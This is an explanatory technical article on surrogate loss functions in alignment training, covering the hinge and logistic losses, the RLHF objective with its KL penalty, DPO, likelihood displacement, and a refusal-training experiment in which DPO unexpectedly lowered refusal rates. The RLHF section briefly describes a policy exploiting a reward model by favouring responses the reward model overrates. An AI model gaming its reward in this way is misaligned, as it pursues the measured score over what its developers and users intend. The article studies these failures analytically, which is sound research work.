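# Convex surrogates in alignment training and the behavior they reward instead

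## What is a surrogate objective, and when does optimizing it achieve what was meant?

A surrogate objective is a quantity that a training procedure optimizes in place of the target objective, which is the quantity its designers care about. The target might be the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses, or the share of its answers that people would prefer to an alternative, and usually nobody knows how to optimize it directly. Machine learning relied on surrogates long before chatbots existed, and statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when optimizing a surrogate gives the right result. Developers who train AI systems to behave well now use the same kind of surrogate for harder targets, such as refusing only what is harmful or staying close to how people behave, and the old guarantees only partly apply. Surrogate bias is the part of a system's wrong behavior that comes from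 the surrogate's form rather than from bad data, a wrong reward or failed optimization.

### Counting mistakes

A count of mistakes is the easiest target to start from. Suppose a program sorts requests into harmful and harmless by computing a score f(x) for each request x and classifying it as harmful if the score is positive. Let the true label t be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The signed score, u = t·f(x), is positive when the program is right and negative when it is wrong. The 0-1 loss is 1 when u ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, and its average over many requests is the program's error rate.

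Neural networks learn by gradient methods, which calculate how the loss would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) moved slightly, then move them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These methods can't learn from the 0-1 loss because its derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, as Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of *Deep Learning*. For example, if a small change in the weights raises a harmful request's score from −0.40 to −0.39, the program is slightly less wrong, but the loss is still 1. Minimizing the 0-1 loss without derivatives is also hard in general. Even for linear classifiers, which compute the score as a weighted sum, finding the weights with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard when no weights get every example right (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine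 Learning*, 2014). No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.

So practitioners replace the count with something smoother. A set of University of Cambridge lecture notes on deep learning describes the step with some candor: "we pluck out of thin air a differentiable loss function" and hope for the best. Three common choices, with the mistake count for comparison, take these values:

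| Loss | Formula | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if u ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Squared | (1 − u)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These losses treat correct answers differently. The hinge loss falls in a straight line until u reaches 1 and is zero from there on, so a correct answer with u = 0.5 still has some loss and one with u = 1 has none. The logistic loss keeps falling as u grows but never reaches zero, so the program can always gain a little from a bigger score. The squared loss falls to zero at u = 1 and then rises again, so at u = 2, where the program is right by a wide margin, the loss is the same as for a score of zero.

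The required lead in the hinge loss is a margin, the amount by which one score must exceed another before a loss stops penalizing the pair. Here the second score is the dividing line at zero, and the margin is 1. In the statistics literature, "margin" often means u itself.

All three replacements are convex, meaning that the graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The 0-1 loss is not convex, because the line from its value at u = −1 to its value at u = 1 passes through 0.5 at u = 0, where the loss is 1. Convexity is useful because any local minimum is also a global one, so a method that only moves downhill can't get stuck at a worse minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a non-convex alternative, the "ramp loss", which caps the hinge loss at 1. It tracks the mistake count much more closely than the hinge loss does, but minimizing it is computationally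 intractable.

A surrogate can also have advantages over the objective it replaces. According to *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a network trained on a close relative of the logistic loss often keeps improving on new examples long after it has stopped making mistakes on its training examples, because the loss continues to push the classes apart. A count of training mistakes would give no further information once it reached zero.

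### When the stand-in leads to the right decision

A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its best value also drives the target to its best value. Suppose 70 of every 100 requests with a certain wording are harmful. Calling all of them harmful produces the fewest mistakes, so if a positive score means "harmful", any positive score will do. The average hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1, the logistic loss at about 0.85 and the squared loss at 0.4. All three scores are positive, so they lead to the same decision. One can recover the 70 percent from the logistic and squared optima, but not from the hinge optimum, which would also be 1 if the share were 51 or 99 percent.

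*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) establishes which convex losses have this property. It calls a loss "classification-calibrated" if, for every input whose two labels are not equally likely, a score on the wrong side always has a strictly higher expected loss than the best available score. It proves that calibration and consistency are equivalent in its setting, and that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its graph has no corner at u = 0, the dividing line, and slopes downward there, so that a small step toward the correct side lowers the loss. The hinge loss is calibrated because it slopes downward at u = 0 and its only corner is at u = 1.

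A loss can be convex and decrease everywhere yet still violate the condition on corners. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0, whose slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. If a wording is harmful 40 percent of the time, the right decision is "harmless", which requires a negative score, but the score that minimizes this loss is exactly zero. Convexity isn't necessary for consistency either, since the smooth S-shaped loss 1 − tanh(ku), with k positive, is calibrated but not convex. Convexity makes the optimization tractable, but it doesn't determine whether the optimum is the right one.

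The same paper also bounds the error rate when training gets close to the optimum without reaching it. With the hinge loss, the error rate exceeds its lowest possible value by no more than the hinge loss exceeds its own. The bound for the squared loss is looser. It is the square root of the excess loss, so an average loss 0.01 above the optimum allows an error rate up to 10 percentage points too high.

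All of this rests on two idealizations. Bartlett and colleagues work with averages over the whole population, as if data were unlimited, and they let f be any measurable function, as if the model could give each input whatever score suited it. They do this to separate the error due to the surrogate from the errors due to a small sample and a limited model. But real models are limited, and the errors interact. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao and colleagues (2020) note that calibration is necessary and sufficient for consistency when the model is unrestricted, but may not be sufficient otherwise. They had to retract a statement in their published version that calibration was enough.

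Minimizing the hinge loss can select a classifier that makes far more mistakes than necessary. Suppose that the program counts the alarming words in a request, multiplies the count by a single learned weight w, and flags the request as harmful if the resulting score is positive. Nine harmful requests contain one alarming word each, and one harmless request, a student's question about a war, contains twenty. Any positive w flags all ten requests and so makes one mistake, which is the best this program can do. But every positive w also puts the total hinge loss above 10, because the student's question scores twenty times as high as each harmful request. The loss reaches its minimum, 9.45, at w = −0.05. With that weight the program calls everything harmless and gets nine of the ten requests wrong, even though every label is correct and the minimization is exact. If the score may also include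 an added constant, the hinge loss can reach zero, with all ten requests classified correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's bound on the error rate includes a separate term for this effect, equal to the lowest hinge loss the model can reach minus the lowest error rate it can reach. Here the term is 0.945 − 0.1 = 0.845, and the actual excess error is 0.8, so the bound is nearly tight. The size of the term depends on the data as well as the loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that the standard preference losses also lose the guarantee for neural networks, even though a large network has billions of weights instead of one and is therefore less restricted.

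### From classifiers to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x, and in this role it is called a policy. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

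The best-known procedure for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its basic form in three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues internet text and train it on example exchanges until it answers questions. Next they collect comparisons in which people, or now often other AI models, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score r(x, y). Finally, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose method the first ChatGPT largely followed, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the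 reinforcement learning. By 2026 RLHF had become one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in some cases, the merging of ten or more specialist models into one.

For a reward model, the target is again based on counting mistakes. It is the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The usual surrogate is the logistic loss of u, where u is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. Mohri and Zhong use this setup, which also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the pairs without a reward model.

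Reinforcement learning then needs a brake, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that chases its score too far will find responses that the model overrates. The standard brake is a penalty on distance from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it was before the current stage of training. The full objective is to maximize the average over prompts of

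E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses that the policy writes and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all responses y.

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. If the policy gave the second answer zero probability, the RLHF penalty would rise only to 0.69 nats, but the swapped version would be infinite. The version with the policy first,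 often called the reverse KL, is large mainly when the policy favors responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists several purposes of the penalty: to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model, to maintain variety in its responses, and to make the optimization problem well-posed. It is doubtful that one term can do all of this, so the claim needs testing. The RLHF objective also has no counterpart to the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. According to *Beyond RLHF* (2025), it has no known justification in learning theory, although many theoretical papers treat it as the ultimate goal and prove that their algorithms converge to its optimum. These proofs don't establish whether that optimum is what anybody wanted.

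These surrogates are convex in different quantities. Preference losses are convex in the difference between two scores, and the KL penalty is convex in the policy's probabilities. An average cost, which developers use to limit how harmful a model's responses are on average, is linear in those probabilities and therefore convex. Tools that explain a model by breaking its internal activity into features are usually meant to use few features at a time. The number of active features changes in jumps, as a count of mistakes does, so some of these tools penalize the sum of the features' sizes instead. This L1 penalty is convex in the feature activations. Some length terms are not convex in anything useful. One is a bonus that depends on how long a response is compared with others sampled for the same prompt. It is easy to compute and train on, and its users don't need it to be convex.

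None of these objectives is convex in the weights of a neural network. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its score is the product a·b for an example whose correct label is +1. The hinge loss is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint, a = b = 0, where a convex function would be at most 0. In 2006, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since returned, still trained with losses that are convex in the score, but going downhill is no longer guaranteed to lead to the best solution.

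### How a surrogate changes behavior

A surrogate can alter what a system does by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

One way a surrogate can fail is that its optimum differs from the target's. Examples are the program that missed nine harmful requests out of ten and the squared loss, which rises beyond u = 1. The KL penalty is another example, since for any β above zero the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is generally not the one with the highest average reward. More computing power doesn't fix this, because better optimization only brings the system closer to the surrogate's optimum.

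Optimizing a surrogate can also achieve what was meant when the surrogate gives good and bad solutions the same value, if something else in training favors the good ones. The hinge loss is zero for every score beyond the margin, and a reward for solving a new task is equally high for a model that keeps its old skills and for one that loses them. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which many policies did well on a new task. Reinforcement learning tended to find ones close in KL divergence to the original model, while training on a fixed set of examples moved the model further away. The size of the move predicted very well how much the model forgot of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). The researchers also varied the ingredients of training separately and found that the difference came from whether the model learned from its own responses, while penalizing wrong responses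 had no discernible effect. The optimizer's tendency was helpful in this case, but nothing in the reward guarantees that it will be in others.

The remaining way to miss what was meant is for the code to optimize something other than the written formula. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so programs usually estimate the KL divergence from samples. The policy writes a response, and the program takes the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm under the reference model. In the two-answer example, this difference is 0.59 for the first answer and −1.61 for the second, and with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 the average is the correct 0.37. But if a programmer uses the sampled difference directly as a loss and lets the software differentiate it, the software treats the sampled answer as fixed and ignores that a change in the policy also changes how often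 each answer comes up. Let p be the probability of the first answer. That answer contributes a derivative of 1/p in a fraction p of the samples, and the second contributes −1/(1 − p) in the remaining fraction 1 − p. Weighted by these frequencies, the contributions are +1 and −1, which cancel, whereas the true derivative of the divergence at p = 0.9 is log 9, or about 2.2. The training log would show the right KL value throughout, even though the penalty's average gradient was zero. Subtracting the same difference from the reward, as many RLHF programs do, gives the correct gradient.

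Other faults can produce similar symptoms, the most familiar being wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for preference data in which some of the recorded choices are reversed. Such data would mislead even a method that could minimize the 0-1 loss directly. A minority vote is not an error if it reflects honest disagreement, as when 40 percent of people really do prefer the second response. Surrogate bias remains even when every label is correct, as the ten requests showed.

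Further training can help distinguish failed optimization from a flawed surrogate. Neural network training rarely ends at a minimum of the surrogate loss. According to *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, it often stops while the gradient is still large, because developers monitor a measure closer to the target and stop when that measure gets worse. If a fault shrinks as the surrogate loss falls further, unfinished optimization was probably the cause. If the fault persists or grows, the cause is more likely the surrogate's optimum, although overfitting to a small sample can look the same and has to be ruled out with fresh data.

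A wrong reward is harder to distinguish from surrogate bias. If a reward model overrates long answers, a policy that maximizes its score will write long answers, and no change to the KL penalty or the learning algorithm removes the cause. But the reward model was itself trained on a surrogate. It may overrate long answers because the people who compared the responses did, or because the preference loss biased its scores toward them. In the second case, the same fault is a surrogate bias in the reward model and a wrong reward for the policy.

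## What does a preference loss reward besides the right ranking?

By late 2025, direct preference optimization (DPO) was the most widely adopted way of learning from preferences, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage for a new family of Japanese models. For each pair of responses, the DPO loss rewards the model for making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can do this even as the preferred response itself becomes less likely. Researchers have observed this, including in models they were training to refuse harmful requests.

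DPO starts from the RLHF objective with its KL penalty. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one for a reward r would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Any policy therefore implies a reward difference for any pair, and DPO puts that difference into the logistic loss, where a reward model's score difference would otherwise go. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, let

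d = log(π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)) − log(π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)).

The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βd)). At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference model, so d is 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO in a family of losses that apply a convex function to this difference. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss (d − 1/(2τ))², which rises again once d exceeds the target 1/(2τ). SLiC uses a hinge. The function determines how hard the loss pushes on pairs that the model already separates well, but in every case the loss depends on the policy only through log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x).

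### Only the gap counts

Suppose that a model gives the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 0.40 each, and all other responses together 0.20. Training with β = 0.1 might lead to either of these outcomes:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Outcome A | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 | 1.21 |
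| Outcome B | 0.792 | 0.0079 | 0.20 | 0.489 | 0.51 |

In both outcomes the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in outcome A the preferred response has become a quarter as likely as it was, and the model nearly always writes something that no rater has compared with anything. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective covers every response and would count against outcome A. In DPO, all that remains of the penalty is the reference model's probabilities for the two responses in the pair. Enough comparisons among all possible responses would determine where the rest of the probability should go, but real datasets contain only two responses per prompt, or a handful.

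The gradient doesn't ensure that the preferred response becomes more likely either. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that each step pushes the preferred response's log-probability, log π(y⁺|x), up and the rejected response's, log π(y⁻|x), down with equal weight, and that the two pushes interact because all the probabilities must add up to 1. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the logarithm gives the rejected response more influence on the loss. Lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap between the log-probabilities by 0.69, whereas raising the preferred response's from 0.40 to 0.41 widens it by only 0.025. The easiest way to reduce the loss is often to make an unlikely rejected response even less likely, which may also lower the probability of the preferred response if the two are similar.

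### Where the probability goes

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss is also falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Unintentional Unalignment* and started with the simplest case they could construct. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts. At its lowest point, the probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 0.21 to 0.96.

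When the preferred answer lost probability, the answers that gained it depended on the pair. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. The results were worse when the two answers had similar meanings. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" raised "No", "Never" and "Maybe". Earlier papers had blamed long responses, interference between training examples or models that were too small, but the effect occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers, so none of these is necessary. It also appeared with IPO and in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

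Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A language model represents the text so far as a vector h, its hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token z by the product W_z·h, where W_z is the token's own vector. The gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" is then (W_No − W_Never)·h, so training to widen it moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. This also changes every other token's score, in proportion to W_z·(W_No − W_Never). The subtraction cancels whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, including most of what makes them negative answers.

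For example, suppose the token vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", with the first coordinate representing agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). Adding this difference to h changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −5 and of "Yes" by +4. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.13, nearly 0 and 0.87. The loss falls because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, but the model's most likely output is now "Yes".

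Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the preferred token up, and Razin and colleagues prove that one-token displacement can't occur if h stays fixed. That counts against a rival account, the "squeezing effect", which Ren and Sutherland derived for a model with fixed h. In their account, pushing down a rejected response mainly benefits tokens that were already likely. Still, *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that probability concentrated on high-confidence outputs in Pythia-410M, a small model. Squeezing may help determine where the probability goes even if it doesn't explain why the preferred response loses it.

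For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity score for each pair, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). The score is A·B − A·A, where A is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and B is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The order of the groups matched the order of displacement exactly in all three models. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely, as expected from DPO. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

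### Training to refuse, and getting compliance

The same researchers then tried DPO on a safety task. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a general-purpose reward model to break ties. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, and nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

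Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

Because the models already refused so often, more than 70 percent of the pairs were two refusals. DPO widened the probability gap between the two, much as it had with "No" and "Never", and some of the probability that both lost went to compliance. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so a bad tie-breaker wasn't the cause. This looks like a clear case of surrogate bias. The labels never ranked compliance above refusal, and the optimizer did lower the loss, but the form of the loss didn't determine what the models would do instead of giving either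 response.

It is less clear how general this is. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the task was unusually narrow. Razin and colleagues don't claim that it happens everywhere, and they point out that DPO has improved many models at following instructions, where many responses are acceptable and displacement is often harmless. Displacement should matter more in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers that found DPO tends to degrade performance on math and reasoning, which is consistent with this, though displacement may not be the only reason.

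### Better pairs or an extra term

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause displacement. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 percent of a dataset is a large loss, and they tested the filter only on this refusal task. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of responses labeled by human raters, which came from many different models and so differed more clearly.

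The other remedy is to add a supervised term, −λ·log π(y⁺|x), which penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The example with outcomes A and B suggests why the term's weight, λ, matters. Adding the term always gives B a lower combined loss than A. But going from the starting point to A lowers the DPO loss by 0.204 and raises −log π(y⁺|x) by 1.386, so if λ is below about 0.147, A still has a lower combined loss than the starting point.

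*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) studied a loss with this supervised term and found that the decline in preferred responses was largely suppressed. It included no run without the term, so it can't show how much displacement the term prevented. Developers may also avoid displacement by how they choose pairs. LLM-jp-4's developers sampled four responses per prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the best with the worst. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* doesn't mention displacement as a reason, but a large difference in score should exclude many near-identical pairs, though not two refusals that the judge happened to score very differently.

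### A low loss and a correct ranking

Displacement concerns what happens outside the pair. Mohri and Zhong ask whether the loss even gets the order within the pair right. The scores may come from a reward model or be the rewards that a DPO policy implies. They look for a guarantee of the form

excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss),

where "excess" means above the best that the model class can reach, and Γ is a function that never decreases and is continuous at zero. (The full version has correction terms, which vanish in the case below.) A useful Γ would shrink to zero as the excess loss does.

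Their theorem assumes a class of models that includes the function that scores everything zero and can rank any given pair correctly. It also assumes that, for any ε > 0, there is some pair whose scores no model in the class can separate by ε or more. Under these conditions, a Γ that holds for all possible data must be at least 1 everywhere, so it guarantees only that at most 100 percent of the pairs are ranked wrongly.

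The proof needs only one pair. Suppose raters always prefer one of two near-synonymous responses, and no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. With β = 1, the best achievable logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−0.01)), or about 0.688. The zero function has a loss of about 0.693, so its excess loss is less than 0.005. But it ties the two responses, and the paper's convention counts the tie as an error here, so its ranking error is 100 percent. A smaller cap brings the excess loss arbitrarily close to zero while the ranking error stays the same.

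This is correct but weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In the proof, however, only the excess loss approaches zero, and the loss never falls below 0.688. Every pair that a model misranks or ties adds at least log 2 to the total logistic loss, so if the average loss is L, at most L/log 2 of the pairs are wrong. That is about 10 percent of pairs at an average loss of 0.07, and none at zero. The bound doesn't help when raters disagree. If they split 70 to 30 on every pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61, and the bound then allows 88 percent of the pairs to be wrong. Excess loss is a better measure in that case.

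The assumptions also probably don't describe large language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that these models satisfy the cap because they are continuous functions. But the cap has to hold for every model in the class at once, and a network whose outputs can grow without limit can turn any small gap into a large one. The paper relies on such growth for a positive result: if the data contain finitely many pairs, the preferences never conflict, and some model ranks every pair correctly, then driving the DPO loss to zero also drives the ranking error to zero. A class can't satisfy both sets of assumptions, since multiplying the scores by a large enough number breaks any cap. Fine-tuned models are probably somewhere in between, because developers train them briefly and often adjust only a small set of added weights. In the theorem's worst case, the model confuses two responses that mean almost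 the same thing, which will rarely matter.

### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a margin γ by applying the loss to u − γ instead of u, where u is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The resulting bound divides the excess loss by the loss of a tied pair, then adds a term for how far the class falls short of the margin. In the example of the near-synonyms with γ = 1, a tie has a loss of 1.313 and the best achievable loss is 1.306. The excess contributes 0.006 to the bound and the shortfall contributes 0.994, for a total of 1, so the margin doesn't provide a useful guarantee in the case that motivated it. A stricter version, in which every model must separate every pair by γ, does provide one. But a continuous network can't meet that requirement if its preference between two responses ever reverses as the prompt changes, because the score difference has to pass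 through zero on the way.

A fixed margin also makes little sense for responses that are nearly the same. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), the paper's new method, therefore sets the margin to τΔ, where Δ is a measure of how much the two responses differ in meaning and τ is a constant. The loss becomes log(1 + e^(−(βd − τΔ))). Mohri and Zhong compared it with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that has a fixed margin and no reference model. They split the test pairs by how similar the responses were and averaged the share of correct rankings over five runs:

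| Model and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO's gains over DPO are around 2 percentage points, except on the most ambiguous pairs, where the gain is 11 points. An automatic judge also preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's in 58.5 percent of comparisons. With 200 prompts, the true rate could be between about 52 and 65 percent from sampling error alone.

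These results don't establish that the theory explains the improvement. In a test on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 while SA-DPO reached 0.003, which the paper attributes to SA-DPO relaxing its requirements for synonyms. But the implied reward gap was about 1.7 with DPO and 6.3 with SA-DPO, so SA-DPO had pushed the near-identical responses much further apart, the opposite of its purpose. The SA-DPO loss also still depends only on the gap, so it would be the same for outcomes A and B above, and it doesn't rule out displacement.

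New preference losses in general warrant some caution. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 DPO variants, five times each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best variant was 4.1 points ahead (p = 0.013), and with only five runs each, the test could easily have missed real differences of that size. The study still estimates that the choice of loss changes performance by roughly 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size.

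### When the model can't express the reward

DPO has another problem with limited models, even without near-synonyms. The derivation of its loss assumes that the policy can be any distribution. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that when the policy is restricted to a smaller class, DPO picks, from the rewards that policies in the class can imply, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the KL divergence for each pair of responses, weighted by how often the pair occurs in the data. If the true reward is among the options, DPO finds it. Otherwise, the reward it picks depends on which pairs the developers collected.

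Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Raters tend to prefer the first, and the policy can raise its probability relative to the third only by increasing θ, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 1 and only those comparisons, DPO settles at θ = 1, where the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 and the average reward falls to 1.85. If all the comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have settled at θ = −0.5 and raised the average reward to 2.2.

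The data in this example are unlimited and follow the assumed preference model exactly, and the optimization is perfect. The fault also differs from displacement, because the response that most comparisons favor does become more likely. With an accurate reward model, RLHF using the same policy class would never end below the starting reward. But a reward model is also a limited network, so it may not be accurate.

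It's hard to say how much a one-parameter policy tells us about a network with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues argue that the problem is typical, because even a large network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses. Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training response, so that the implied reward can match the true one. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1 percent after training with DPO, and 39.3 percent after training with AuxDPO. DPO lowered its scores in several subjects, including history and law. AuxDPO's large improvement fits the theory, but the extra variables could help for other reasons, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

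### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often open models trained on preferences gave the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most did so for fewer than 60 percent of pairs on common datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42 percent of pairs correctly, or 54 percent after an adjustment for length, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Perfectly optimizing their training objective would typically have produced 98 or 99 percent.

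If Mohri and Zhong score pairs by implied reward, as their paper's definitions suggest, these figures aren't comparable with the 70 to 80 percent in the table above. The implied reward ranks a pair correctly if training has shifted the policy toward the preferred response, relative to the reference model. The policy's own ranking can still be wrong, because the reference model may have given the rejected response a much higher probability. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it is at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313. With c = 50, it has to fall below 0.007. Such values of c aren't unusual, since a difference of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens already gives 10.

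Even the optimal DPO policy can rank two responses in the wrong order. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer response A to response B. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model made B 100 times as likely as A, B is still more likely under the optimal policy.

Chen and colleagues trained three models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO and tracked how they ranked the training pairs. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, DPO had mainly widened the gap between responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly. It had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

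More recent evidence shows that DPO can teach a simple choice. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular item, such as a bolt cutter, from a list of four or five. On lists with new alternatives, the models picked the right item 88 percent of the time, up from 27 percent before training. These conditions are about as favorable to DPO as they can be, because the answers are short and clearly different, so the starting gap between them is small and they share little that could lower the probability of both.

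Ranking accuracy may also be the wrong target. It is measured on preselected pairs of responses, and the model may almost never produce either response in a pair. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that the only measures that account for both the preferences in the data and how often the model produces each response are the win rate and its variants. The win rate is the probability that a rater prefers the model's response to a competitor's, and the variants apply an increasing function to the preference probabilities. They also prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate.

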